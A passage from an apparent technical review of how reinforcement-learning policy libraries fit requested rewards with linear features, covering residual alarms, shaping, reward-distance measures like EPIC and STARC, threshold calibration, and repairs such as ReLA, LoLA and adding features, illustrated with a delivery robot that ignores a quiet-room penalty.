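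At d = 500, the model still had policies that reached the goal about 80% of the time, but least squares picked ones that reached it 9% of the time, so policy coverage was not the problem. Adding features to a fixed set cannot raise the residual on the labelled data. Here each model learned its features from scratch, so the residual may not have fallen with every increase in d, but a user who kept adding features to improve the fit could easily have ended up with a much worse agent.

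With state observations, success fell rather than rose in 8 of the 45 combinations of features and domain. The largest drops were from 51.5% to 45.7% for forward-backward features in a large maze, and from 19.5% to 13.3% for ICVF features in a task with a single cube. Performance also fell slightly on average in two walker tasks, standing and running. Most of these results use three random seeds, so the small differences in either direction mean little.

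Least squares was also a weak baseline on the humanoid. Across five pretrained models it reached 0.496 of expert performance, while the older method of weighting labels by exp(10r) reached 0.613. BLS reached 0.648 when it started from the least-squares vector and 0.700 when it started from the weighted one. Weighting high rewards more heavily therefore achieves much of the humanoid gain over least squares, although the ordering loss improved on both starting points.

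Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering objective is an empirical surrogate for matching the best policy's visits, and that the right λ depends on how sparse the reward is. Preserving the order also can't guarantee the right behaviour. Penalties of 1 and 5 per step both rank a delivery above an ordinary step, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to make a long trip.

BLS would not help the delivery robot either. It can correct a poor choice of weights, but it can't add the missing feature, without which every task vector gives the quiet room and a corridor the same fitted reward. The grouping also discards the size of the penalty, since steps with penalties of 21 and 1 both belong to the low-reward group.

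### What the written reward leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot's user wants it to avoid the quiet room but forgets to say so. The stated request is then only for quick deliveries, which is exactly in the span, so the residual is zero everywhere and R² is 1. The robot takes the short route through the quiet room and loses the same 16 as before, measured by the reward the user intended.

No residual can detect that the written reward omits something the user wanted, because the residual compares the written reward with the fitted one, and the user's intention appears in neither. Better features, more labels or a different labelling distribution won't reveal the omission. Such omissions are hard to avoid. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to account for arrival time, comfort, traffic law and many other things that are hard to measure or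 weigh.

In their pandemic simulation, a policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and the written reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The policy used for comparison scored −12.26 on the true reward, a policy optimised for the written reward scored −29.57, and one trained on the true reward scored −2.65. A library whose features covered every term of the written reward would still have shown a residual of zero.

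There are also theoretical reasons to expect large losses. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which found that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the features that matter can be arbitrarily bad.

Sometimes the user knows the right reward but writes a different one for convenience. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so designers often replace them with denser ones that reward apparent progress. A policy library gives them another reason to do this, since a smooth reward for getting closer to a goal may fit the features much better than a reward for reaching it. The smaller residual then shows that the library can express the substitute,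 but not whether the substitute leads to the behaviour the user wanted.

For the same reason, rewriting a request until its residual falls is a poor way to repair it. Deleting the quiet-room penalty would lower the delivery robot's RMSE from 0.200 to 0, but the robot would still take the same route.

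## Deciding how large a residual should raise an alarm

The quiet-room penalty leaves an RMSE of only 0.200 but lowers the delivery robot's return by 16. Other requests leave an RMSE ten times as large without lowering its return. An alarm threshold low enough to catch the quiet-room penalty would therefore also flag many harmless requests.

### Misfit that cannot change the best policy

Label noise is the simplest case, because it raises the RMSE but mostly averages out in the fit. If the labels on the robot's log had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the RMSE would be at least about 1, but the fitted penalty per step would be off by only about 0.01.

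Misfit at states no policy can reach, such as points inside the walls, is also harmless. The user should still delete the labels at those states before fitting, because they affect the weights as well as the RMSE.

Some terms in a reward add the same amount to the return of every policy. A payment for starting an episode is one example. A more common one is potential-based shaping, which designers use to reward progress. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds this term to the reward for each transition:

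γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is minus the distance to the delivery point and there is no discounting, the robot earns 1 for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away. Over a path from s₀ to s_T, the intermediate potentials cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from s₀ then changes by −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. If episodes end, Φ must be zero in the final state, because otherwise the term can favour policies that finish early or late.

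Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved a converse, that if an added term is not potential-based shaping, it changes the best policy for some environment and reward. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular building, but showing this requires knowing the building.

### When a harmless term corrupts the weights

Suppose the delivery robot's user doesn't mind the quiet room and wants only quick deliveries, with a reward of −1 per transition and +10 for a delivery. The user also adds a bonus on the first step of every episode, as a shaping term whose potential is negative at the start and zero everywhere else. The bonus occurs once in each of the 500 logged episodes, and the library has no feature for the first step. The robot chooses the six-step route or the ten-step detour at the start and keeps to it. Rewards are not discounted.

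| Request | Fitted reward per step | RMSE | R² | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-room penalty of 20, no bonus | −1.002 | 0.200 | 0.992 | 16 |
| Start bonus of 10 | −0.474 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Start bonus of 20 | +0.053 | 4.35 | 0.17 | 4 |

With a bonus of 10, the RMSE is eleven times as large as in the quiet-room case, but the robot correctly takes the short route. With a bonus of 20, it takes the detour and loses 4, even though both routes collect the same bonus.

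The original bonus could not change the best policy, so the loss comes from the fit. As with the pickup reward, the regression spreads the 500 bonuses evenly over the 9,500 transitions that aren't deliveries, so each of those steps gains 1/19 of a bonus. Without discounting, the fitted reward favors longer routes once the bonus exceeds 19, because the reward for each step is then positive. With γ = 0.99, discounting penalizes delay, so the threshold rises to about 20.7.

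The user can prevent this by giving the nuisance term its own column in the regression, equal to 1 on first steps and 0 elsewhere. The fit is then exact, with weights of 10 for a delivery, −1 for the constant and 20 for the first step. The user discards the first-step weight and gives the library the other two.

This also works for shaping terms whose potential the user doesn't know. The user picks some functions χ of the state that are zero in the final state, such as coarse position indicators, and adds a column γχ(s′) − χ(s) for each. Any combination of these columns is a shaping term, so the user can safely discard their weights. But with too many columns, the user again has too few labels to fit them reliably. If every state appeared only once in the log, a suitable potential could reproduce any reward exactly, so the user should check the fit on held-out episodes.

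For other nuisance columns, the user needs a reason to believe the term is harmless. A column for entering the quiet room would also reduce the residual to zero, but the robot would still drive into the room.

### Reward distances that ignore shaping

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues against comparing rewards by their squared difference. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes it differ hugely from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two nearly equal rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders.

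Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. The user has both the requested and the fitted reward, so EPIC can compare them directly. The first step puts each reward into a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. If a shaping term changes r(s, a, s′) through the potential of s or s′, the expectation changes by the opposite amount, so rewards that differ only by shaping get the same standard form. The second step computes the correlation c between the two standard forms over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − c)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

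*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC as an objective. A library user could similarly choose the task vector by minimising EPIC instead of the squared error. But EPIC shares the RMSE's weakness when decisive states are rare. For the quiet-room request, the EPIC distance measured on the log is about 0.05.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward they built to defeat such measures. In their maze, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward equals the true one everywhere except at one remote state, where it pays more than the goal does. They compared it with rewards learned in other ways, measured the distance to the true reward under three coverage distributions, and trained policies on each reward. The distances in this table are multiplied by 1,000:

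| Reward | Random actions | Expert policy | Mixture of both | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state-only) | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19. When coverage comes from random actions or the expert policy, Mirage looks like the best of the four rewards, although it produces the worst policy. Random actions seldom reach the remote state, and the expert policy gains nothing by going there. Only the mixture gets around the wall and strays far enough to reach that state. For the three learned rewards, the choice of coverage made less than a twofold difference and did not change their order.

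Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret that includes the coverage explicitly:

regret ≤ 16K‖r‖₂/(1 − γ) · (EPIC distance)

K must be large enough that, at every time step, each reward's optimal policy is at most K times as likely to make any given transition as the coverage distribution is. The delivery robot always enters the quiet room on the third step of its short route, but that transition makes up only one in 10,000 of those in the log. K is therefore at least 10,000, which makes the guarantee useless even when the distance is tiny.

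EPIC can also miss the harm from the start bonus. It ignores constant offsets, which is correct only if tasks never end, as the theory assumes. With a bonus of 20, the fitted reward is about 0.05 per step and 9 for a delivery, while the part of the request that matters is −1 per step and 9 for a delivery. On the logged transitions, these rewards differ only by scale and a constant, so the EPIC distance between them is 0, even though they favour different routes. Adding transitions in a finished state with zero reward lets EPIC detect the difference.

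The standard form needs rewards for random pairs of states, including many that the robot could never move between in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's own measure, DARD, uses the environment's actual transitions instead. The problem matters less if the requested reward is a script, which can compute a reward for any pair of states, than if it comes from a person, who cannot label transitions that never happen.

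Impossible transitions can also make opposite rewards look similar. Suppose two opposite rewards are both given the same large bonus on transitions that can never happen. If the coverage distribution includes those transitions, the rewards become almost perfectly correlated, although the best policy for one is still the worst for the other. Skalse and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small regret relative to the range of possible returns.

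Their alternative, STARC, is a family of distances that use the environment's dynamics. One way to compute the standard form is to pick any policy π and take

E[r(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

The advantage of action a in state s is the amount that taking a, and then following π, adds to the expected return compared with following π from the start. For a fixed π, the advantage is linear in the reward, so a user can compute it for the residual alone. If the residual's advantage is zero for every state and action, the residual adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start state and cannot affect the choice between them.

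STARC scales the standard forms and then measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so the worst-case regret is small exactly when the distance is small. The constants in these bounds depend on the environment, so the theorem doesn't provide an alarm level.

In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norms. Switching STARC to sums of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. The choice of norms therefore matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Most of the rewards were random numbers, and a user's requests will have more structure.

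Another of their experiments shows that an alarm level taken from theory can be too low. On a simulated robot arm, they estimated the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. They suspect the estimate was too high because it sums absolute values, so sampling errors add up instead of cancelling. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

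STARC's dependence on the environment is mostly an advantage here, because a library is tied to one environment anyway, but it means that a harmless residual can become harmful when the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards on a small grid that lead to the same best route if the agent always moves as intended, but to different routes if it might slip off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases.

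### Residual and performance in an experiment

Barreto and colleagues expected performance to decline gradually for rewards outside the span. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) measured this decline directly in *Successor Feature Representations*. Their agent walks through four connected rooms to a goal and can pick up objects on the way. Each object is a box or a triangle, and is either orange or blue. Five features record the colour and shape of an object when the agent picks it up, and whether the agent has reached the goal.

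Although a weighted sum of these features can reward orange objects and boxes, it cannot reward orange boxes and blue triangles while penalising the other two kinds. The best linear fit to that request gives every object a reward of 0.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda drew a random reward between −1 and 1 for each kind of object, set the goal's reward to 1, and fitted a linear model to each reward function. They sorted the functions into seven groups by the model's mean absolute error, with 300 tasks in each. One agent used ordinary successor features and the linear fit. The other used their method, which predicts how often each combination of features will occur and can therefore use the exact reward. In the group with errors around 0.125, the two agents earned about the same total return. As the error rose, the successor-feature agent fell further behind, and in the group around 1.625 it earned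 less than half as much as the other agent.

This is good evidence that performance falls as misfit grows, but the numbers do not transfer to other libraries:

- The fit gave equal weight to the six possible feature vectors, however often the agent met them. An RMSE from logged data would weight them very differently.
- The comparison is with another learning agent and not with the best possible return. That agent also did better on tasks with no misfit at all, so part of the gap may have other causes.
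- Both agents kept learning for 20,000 steps on each task. A library that has to act immediately could do worse.
- The scale of the error is unclear. The best least-squares fit to these rewards is never off by more than 1 on any kind of object, so its mean error can't be 1.625. The figures may be sums over the six feature vectors, in which case 1.625 means about 0.4 per kind of object, or the fits may have been worse than the best available.
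- Each group is an average over 300 tasks, which hides whether every task lost a little or a few lost a lot.

In their second environment, an agent drives around a two-dimensional plane, and its features are the distances to three markers. The reward peaks at preferred distances, so no linear function of the features can reproduce it. The agent with ordinary successor features did worse than one that learned every task from scratch, which shows that a library that fits the reward badly can be worse than no library.

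### Calibrating the alarm

A residual needs a scale before anyone can call it large. The most useful one is the difference in return between policies. Rollouts of two stored policies, labelled with the requested reward, give each policy's fitted return and residual return. For the policy the library selected and any rival, the user can then calculate

(rival's residual return − selected policy's residual return) / (selected policy's fitted return − rival's fitted return)

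The denominator is the margin by which the selected policy beats the rival under the fitted reward. If the ratio is above 1, the residual more than cancels this margin and the rival is better under the requested reward. The ratio for the quiet room is 20.01/4.01, or about 5. With the start bonus of 10, it is −1.1, because the residual adds to the selected route's margin. With the bonus of 20, it is 20. The ratio classifies all three cases correctly, while the RMSE is lowest for the most harmful one.

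A user with these rollouts could compare the requested returns directly. The ratio also shows how close the decision is to reversing. At 0.9, a slightly larger misfit would reverse it. But the ratio can't reveal a good policy that is missing from the library or from the sample of policies the user ran.

The rollouts may be too expensive to repeat for every request. In that case the user can calibrate a cheaper statistic once, on tasks with known answers:

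1. Collect requests like those the library will receive, and keep them out of its training. Include some in the span, some with misfit known to be harmless, and some with missing features that matter.
2. Find the best return for each, by exact planning in a small simulator or by training an ordinary agent for a long time. If this agent is undertrained, the measured regret will be too low.
3. Run the library on each request and record the regret, divided by the difference between the best and worst returns. Skalse and colleagues scale regret the same way, so that a loss of 4 counts for more when returns range over 5 than when they range over 5,000.
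4. Compute several statistics for each request, such as the RMSE, 1 − R², the largest residual, the mean absolute residual along the selected policy, and a STARC distance.
5. Plot regret against each statistic, and keep the one that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
6. Choose the level by the costs of misses and false alarms.

The tasks should include small misfits as well as large ones. Skalse and colleagues took 16 evenly spaced steps from one random reward to another. For a library, the user can vary the size of the term that doesn't fit. The delivery robot starts to lose return when the quiet-room penalty exceeds 4, the return lost to the detour's four extra steps, and the RMSE at that point is 0.04. With the start bonus, the loss begins at an RMSE of 4.1. An alarm set at 0.04 would go off for a harmless start bonus of 0.2, while one set at 4.1 would miss a quiet-room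 penalty of 400. No single RMSE level works for both, even with the same robot, library and log. In the plot from step 5, harmful and harmless requests would be mixed together at the same RMSE, which is a reason to choose another statistic.

For step 6, suppose that 20 of 200 calibration tasks are harmful and the user is considering two levels:

| Level | Harmful tasks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
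| Low | 1 of 20 | 60 of 180 |
| High | 5 of 20 | 10 of 180 |

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the low level's one miss and 60 false alarms give a total loss of 49 + 60 = 109, and the high level's five misses and 10 false alarms give 245 + 10 = 255, so the low level is better. If a miss is only five times as bad, the losses are 65 and 35, and the high level is better.

The share of harmful requests matters as well, and calibration sets usually contain too many of them. Suppose that only 1% of real requests are harmful. Among 2,000 requests, the low level then misses 1 and raises 660 false alarms, while the high level misses 5 and raises 110. Even if a miss costs 49 times as much, the high level is now cheaper, at 355 against 709. In general, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

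(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 2% for a ratio of 49.

Verifying a small probability takes many tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of requests below the alarm level are harmful takes about 150 calibration tasks with no harmful results, by the same arithmetic as for labelling rare states. Even then, the calibration provides little evidence about kinds of request missing from the calibration set. The user also has to repeat the calibration after changing the features, the stored policies or the labelling distribution, since any of these can change how the statistic relates to regret.

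### Detecting a missing feature from human behaviour

A closely related problem arises when robots learn from people. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that models a person's objective as a weighted sum of known features. Its hypothesis space is the set of all such sums, which corresponds to the reward span. The robot has to infer the weights θ from the way a person moves or pushes the arm, because it receives no reward labels.

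The robot models the person as choosing a trajectory x with probability proportional to exp(−βθᵀΦ(x)), where θᵀΦ(x) is the trajectory's cost and θ has length 1. β measures how closely the behaviour follows the modelled cost, from choices that look random at β = 0 to choices that look nearly optimal at high β. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ, and the robot can raise a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold.

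They illustrate this with an arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The features are the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights with the highest β. A real person's imperfect demonstration of the same preference gave the right weights with a somewhat lower β. Another simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. The robot's belief spread over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

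For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so it uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. A push straight down reduces the distance to the table efficiently, so β̂ is high. A mostly sideways push takes more effort than needed to produce the same change in the known features, which suggests that the person wants something else.

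Bobu and colleagues calibrated β̂ much as a library user would calibrate a residual. They told participants what to correct, so they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. They then fitted one distribution to β̂ for corrections the robot's features could explain and another to β̂ for corrections they couldn't. The two distributions give a probability that the robot's features explain a new correction, and the user can compare that probability directly with the threshold above.

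They also found the same kind of leakage as with the start bonus. In one example, a person kept correcting the arm to hold a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was the distance to the table. With β fixed, the robot attributed the corrections to that feature, learned a wrong weight for it and began to oscillate. When β was estimated instead, the robot mostly ignored the corrections.

β differs from a residual because it depends on behaviour. A start bonus or a shaping term does not change what a person with that objective would do, so neither lowers β. It also works for requests that consist of a demonstration and have no explicit reward. If someone guides the delivery robot along the ten-step detour, no weights on deliveries and steps can make that route the single best choice when both shorter and longer routes exist. One demonstration can therefore provide evidence of a missing feature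 that appears only once in 10,000 labels.

However, a residual is better than β at distinguishing a missing feature from clumsiness. Having someone label the same transition twice shows how noisy the labels are, but a single odd trajectory could reflect a mistake or a preference. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may fit an input fairly well with the wrong features and treat the rest as noise. This risk grows with the number of features, because with more of them the robot can fit almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot needs many varied inputs, since some weights may fit each one, but eventually no single set of weights will fit them all.

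## What to do when the request appears to be out of span

After an alarm, the user can do anything from rereading the request to training a new policy from scratch. It makes sense to try the options in order of effort, starting with the least, because the easy checks also show which of the more laborious repairs could work.

### Find out what the library would ignore

If the requested reward is a sum of terms, the user can fit each term separately. Least squares is linear in the labels, so the task vectors of the terms add up to the task vector of the whole request, and the residuals add up too. For the delivery robot, this gives:

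| Term | Task vector | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for every transition | (0, −1) | 0 |
| +10 for a delivery | (10, 0) | 0 |
| −20 for entering the quiet room | (0.002, −0.002) | 0.200 |

The root mean square of the quiet-room term is 0.200 both before and after the fit, so the library would ignore the term. The user should be told plainly that the robot will treat the quiet room like any other corridor and that its planned route goes through the room.

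A reward that comes from a person's labels has no terms to separate, but the user can compare the transitions that have the largest residuals to a random sample and look for differences that the features don't record, such as position, time of day or objects in view. A negative residual means that the library's features omit a penalty, and a positive one means that they omit a bonus. Averaging the residual over each common kind of transition also helps, because the request with the pickup bonus failed through an error of only −0.105 on ordinary steps.

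The delivery robot's list has only one large entry, so there is no pattern to find, and the entry could be a labelling mistake. Labelling a few more visits to the same room, in a simulator if necessary, would show whether it is.

To find out what kind of repair the library needs, the user can fit the labels again with a flexible model, such as a decision tree, that receives only φ as input. If this model predicts held-out labels much better than the weighted sum does, the features contain the necessary information and the only problem is the linear form. If it does no better, the features are missing some of that information, as they are for the quiet room.

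This doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but it lets the user decide whether the ignored part matters. A user who wants to keep the robot out of the room might forbid the action that enters it. This is risky because the successor features still predict a route through the room, so the robot may drive up to the door and stay there.

### Estimate what the misfit costs, and search the library

The next step is to find out how much the residual is worth under the policy the library selected. Sikchi and colleagues apply to the action values of a fixed policy π the same split that the regret identity applies to returns:

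Q_r(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw + Q_e(s, a)

Q_e is the action value of the residual, and it obeys the usual recursion

Q_e(s, a) = E[e + γQ_e(s′, π(s′))]

so any method that learns action values can learn it, with e in place of the reward. A network that does this is a residual critic. For the delivery robot, adding the residual returns of −19.59 and 0.02 to the library's forecasts for the short route and the detour reverses the choice.

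For forward-backward models, Sikchi and colleagues show that the correction is the product of two errors, the residual and the error in the model's prediction of where the policy will go. If either error is zero, the correction is zero.

Their first algorithm, ReLA, uses a residual critic to search for a better task vector:

1. Start from the task vector z that regression selects.
2. Act with that policy plus some random noise, and store the rewards received.
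3. Train the residual critic on the stored transitions.
4. Change z slightly in the direction that raises the corrected value, and return to step 2.

The critic has layers of 64 units, compared with 1,024 for a critic trained from scratch, on the reasoning that it only has to correct an error. A small residual can still have a complicated value function, so 64 units may not always be enough. ReLA also keeps the forecast for the original policy frozen while z changes, so the critic has to account for the difference between the old and new policies as well as the residual. Holding z fixed would isolate the residual's value.

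The second algorithm, LoLA, searches for a better task vector without a residual critic. It draws several task vectors near the current one, runs the policy for each from the same state for 50 to 250 steps, and scores each vector by the actual rewards plus the library's forecast of later rewards. It then moves the current vector towards those that scored above the average of the others. LoLA has to return the agent to the same state for each run, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot.

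Sikchi and colleagues tested both on 64 tasks, of which 45 involved a simulated humanoid, using four kinds of pretrained model. Performance rose by 10–40% over the policies that regression had selected. LoLA gained about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on the humanoid after only 20 episodes. ReLA's performance often fell before it improved, mainly in a task where a point mass must navigate to a goal. Retraining the whole policy network instead caused much larger drops, and on the humanoid it destroyed the pretrained behaviour within a few steps.

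ReLA and LoLA change only the task vector, so the better policies they find must already have been in the library. The results don't show that the reward's misfit kept regression from finding them. LoLA does not model the residual, and on the humanoid ReLA did no better with a residual critic than with an ordinary one.

Tu and colleagues later ran both algorithms on OGBench with 20 episodes per task, as baselines for their own method. The average success rates were much less encouraging:

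| Features | Regression | ReLA | LoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 10.2% | 12.8% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FB | 40.8% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 12.8% | 32.0% |
| Average | 28.7% | 20.8% | 27.7% |

The smaller budget probably explains part of ReLA's result. Sikchi and colleagues trained for 300 episodes, and ReLA may still be in its early drop after only 20. The budget can't be the whole explanation, since LoLA had made clear gains after 20 episodes in the original experiments.

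The tasks also differ, because OGBench rewards only success. If all of LoLA's trial runs miss the goal, they collect the same reward, and their scores differ only through the library's forecast, which has little weight after a long run (0.13 after 100 steps at γ = 0.98). LoLA then gets almost no signal for changing its starting policy, which is consistent with its results staying close to regression's. ReLA keeps training a critic on data without any successes and can drift away from a good starting point. Its success rate in one large maze fell from 50.7% to zero with TD-JEPA features, but it improved on regression in all four manipulation domains with forward-backward features.

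This kind of search is therefore worth trying when ordinary episodes already differ in reward and it is practical to run a few hundred of them. The original vector is worth replacing only if the new one earns more reward in separate test runs. If new episodes are hard to collect, refining the task vector offline is the better choice, and it reached 35.1% in the same comparison.

Neither algorithm can find a policy the library doesn't have. No task vector sends the delivery robot on the detour, so the search can't find that route. Acting directly on the corrected action values would work, but the critic must first learn about the quiet room from visits to it. Outside a simulator, the robot would have to disturb people repeatedly before it learned to take the detour.

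### Add the missing quantity

A more lasting fix is to enlarge the span. For the delivery robot, this means adding a third cumulant feature that equals 1 when the robot enters the quiet room. Regression then returns w = (10, −1, −20) with zero residual, even though the log contains only one visit to that room.

Each stored policy now needs one more successor feature, the expected discounted number of entries into the room. Learning it changes neither the policies nor their existing successor features. For the short route, the new feature's value at the start is 0.98, which lowers the forecast from 3.66 to −15.94.

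Training a residual critic is nearly equivalent to adding a feature, because Q_e is the successor feature of one extra cumulant, e, with weight 1. For the delivery robot, storing e as a feature would give the same span as adding the quiet-room feature, since the quiet-room penalty is the only part of the request the library lacks. But if the request also included a bonus for visiting the kitchen, which the library lacks too, e would combine the penalty and the bonus in fixed proportions. Separate features for the quiet room and the kitchen would let later users weight them independently.

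If nobody can name the missing quantity, the user can add the requested reward itself as a feature, as Barreto and colleagues do with the rewards of earlier tasks. Each successor feature is then the ordinary action value of a stored policy on one of those tasks. The agent can learn it from the rewards it receives, so errors in a learned φ don't carry over into ψ.

They tested this in a simulated room that the agent sees only through camera images. The agent collects televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task assigns a reward to each kind of object. They also tried a set of earlier tasks that could represent only rewards that are the same for hats and balloons. Performance on tasks that rewarded the two differently fell in some cases, but usually not by much.

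A new feature also requires new policies. Barreto and colleagues imagine that all the earlier tasks punish the agent for picking up objects instead of rewarding it. The span is the same, but the best policy for every earlier task is now to stand still. A library of such policies is little help to a user who wants objects collected.

The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose its only stored policy takes the shortest route and turns back towards the quiet room after any single step aside. The forecast for every first step then includes the penalty of 20, but the robot still goes through the room because GPI evaluates only one-step departures from the stored policies. To avoid the room, the robot needs a policy trained for w = (10, −1, −20).

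The library can help with that training. In Barreto and colleagues' method, the agent acts by GPI from the start, uses the resulting data to learn the successor features of a new policy, and includes the new policy in GPI while still learning it. The policy then joins the library. In the camera experiments, this agent beat the alternatives on almost all test tasks. An agent that used only the old policies did well almost immediately but stopped improving, and ordinary learning eventually overtook it on some tasks.

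Adding a feature to a behavioural foundation model takes more work, because the task vector gets longer and the model has no policies for the new weights until it has trained on them.

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that when a finite library is a convex coverage set, the number of policies in it often grows exponentially with the number of features. They add a meta-policy, which chooses a new weight vector in each state and passes it to GPI. Together, the meta-policy and GPI can produce every policy in the set from fewer stored policies. Their algorithm trains another policy only when it finds a task that the current combination can't solve optimally.

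### Choose features for requests nobody has made yet

A designer who is about to retrain the library anyway may want features that also work well for rewards outside their span. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* derives the best features for three kinds of random task: noise over all states, a single goal, and a scattering of rewards and penalties. In all three cases, the best features are the rewards with the largest advantages relative to the size of the reward, so the limited number of features captures the distinctions that most affect the choice of action. When γ is close to 1 and the environment is deterministic, these features are broad patterns that vary slowly across the environment.

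The theory applies to policies that stay close to a reference policy, and it doesn't come with an algorithm for learning the features. It does include a useful warning about comparing feature sets. For random noise and random goals, the average squared Bellman error depends only on the number of independent features. (The Bellman error is the amount by which a predicted value differs from the reward plus the discounted next prediction.) With exact successor features, the forecast ψᵀw satisfies

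ψᵀw − γE[ψ(s′, π(s′))ᵀw] = φᵀw

so its Bellman error is φᵀw − r, which is the residual with its sign reversed. In a grid world with 416 state-action pairs, any 50 independent features leave 366/416, or 88%, of the squared reward unexplained on average, whether they are good features or bad ones. Random test requests therefore can't show which features are better. A collection of real requests can, because real requests have structure.

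Learned features also need to stay different from one another. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features to predict the features of the next few states from the current features and the actions taken. During training, the feature vectors of different states became more alike, which shrinks the span. They fixed this with a penalty on the difference between E[φφᵀ] and the identity matrix. Even a small weight on the penalty significantly improved returns.

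With the penalty, this simple method performed about as well as more complicated ones, though results varied by task. A four-legged robot scored 733 on jumping, compared with 567 for a forward-backward model, but a walker scored 493 on flipping, compared with 977. On datasets that cover only a narrow range of behaviour, the simple method beat the others in five of six tasks.

Diverse features can still miss rare events. Jajoo and colleagues scale every feature vector to length √d. Suppose the features are exactly whitened, and some w gives a reward of 1 in a group of states that makes up a share p of the data, and 0 everywhere else. Then ‖w‖² = p, and inside the group

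1 = φᵀw ≤ ‖φ‖‖w‖ = √(dp)

so p must be at least 1/d. With 512 features, the span can't contain a reward for any single group of states rarer than one in 512. The penalty doesn't enforce whitening exactly, so real models have some leeway, but one transition in 10,000 is far below this limit. A designer who cares about the quiet room should add a feature for it by hand.

### Drop the linear form

If the flexible model fits the labels but the weighted sum doesn't, the easiest fix is often to add a feature computed from the existing ones. For the robot whose reward was v − 0.2v², adding v² as a third feature is enough.

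Reinke and Alameda-Pineda offer a more general solution. For each stored policy, their method learns ξ(s, a, φ), the expected discounted number of times that each feature vector φ will occur. The value of the policy under any reward R(φ) is then

Q(s, a) = Σ R(φ)ξ(s, a, φ)

where the sum runs over all possible feature vectors. This is how it handles the request for orange boxes and blue triangles.

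The drawback is the number of possible feature vectors. Three features with 11 possible values each have 1,331 combinations, and 50 such features have about 10⁵². For continuous features, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda treated each feature separately, which reduces the 1,331 combinations to 33 values. This works only if the reward is a sum of separate functions of the individual features, so it rules out rewards that depend on an interaction between two features. If the features are not divided into bins, the sum over feature vectors becomes an integral that is generally intractable.

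*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) avoids projecting the reward by representing behaviour instead. The time a policy spends on each state-action pair has to satisfy linear equations, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. All solutions have the form Φw + b, where w describes a behaviour rather than a task, and Φ and b depend on the environment but not on the policy or the reward.

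For example, a robot starts in room A and can either stay where it is or switch to room B and back. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of discounted time in which it chooses to stay in A and in B. The equations determine the other two shares:

switching from A: (1 − w₁ − γw₂)/(1 + γ)
switching from B: (γ − γw₁ − w₂)/(1 + γ)

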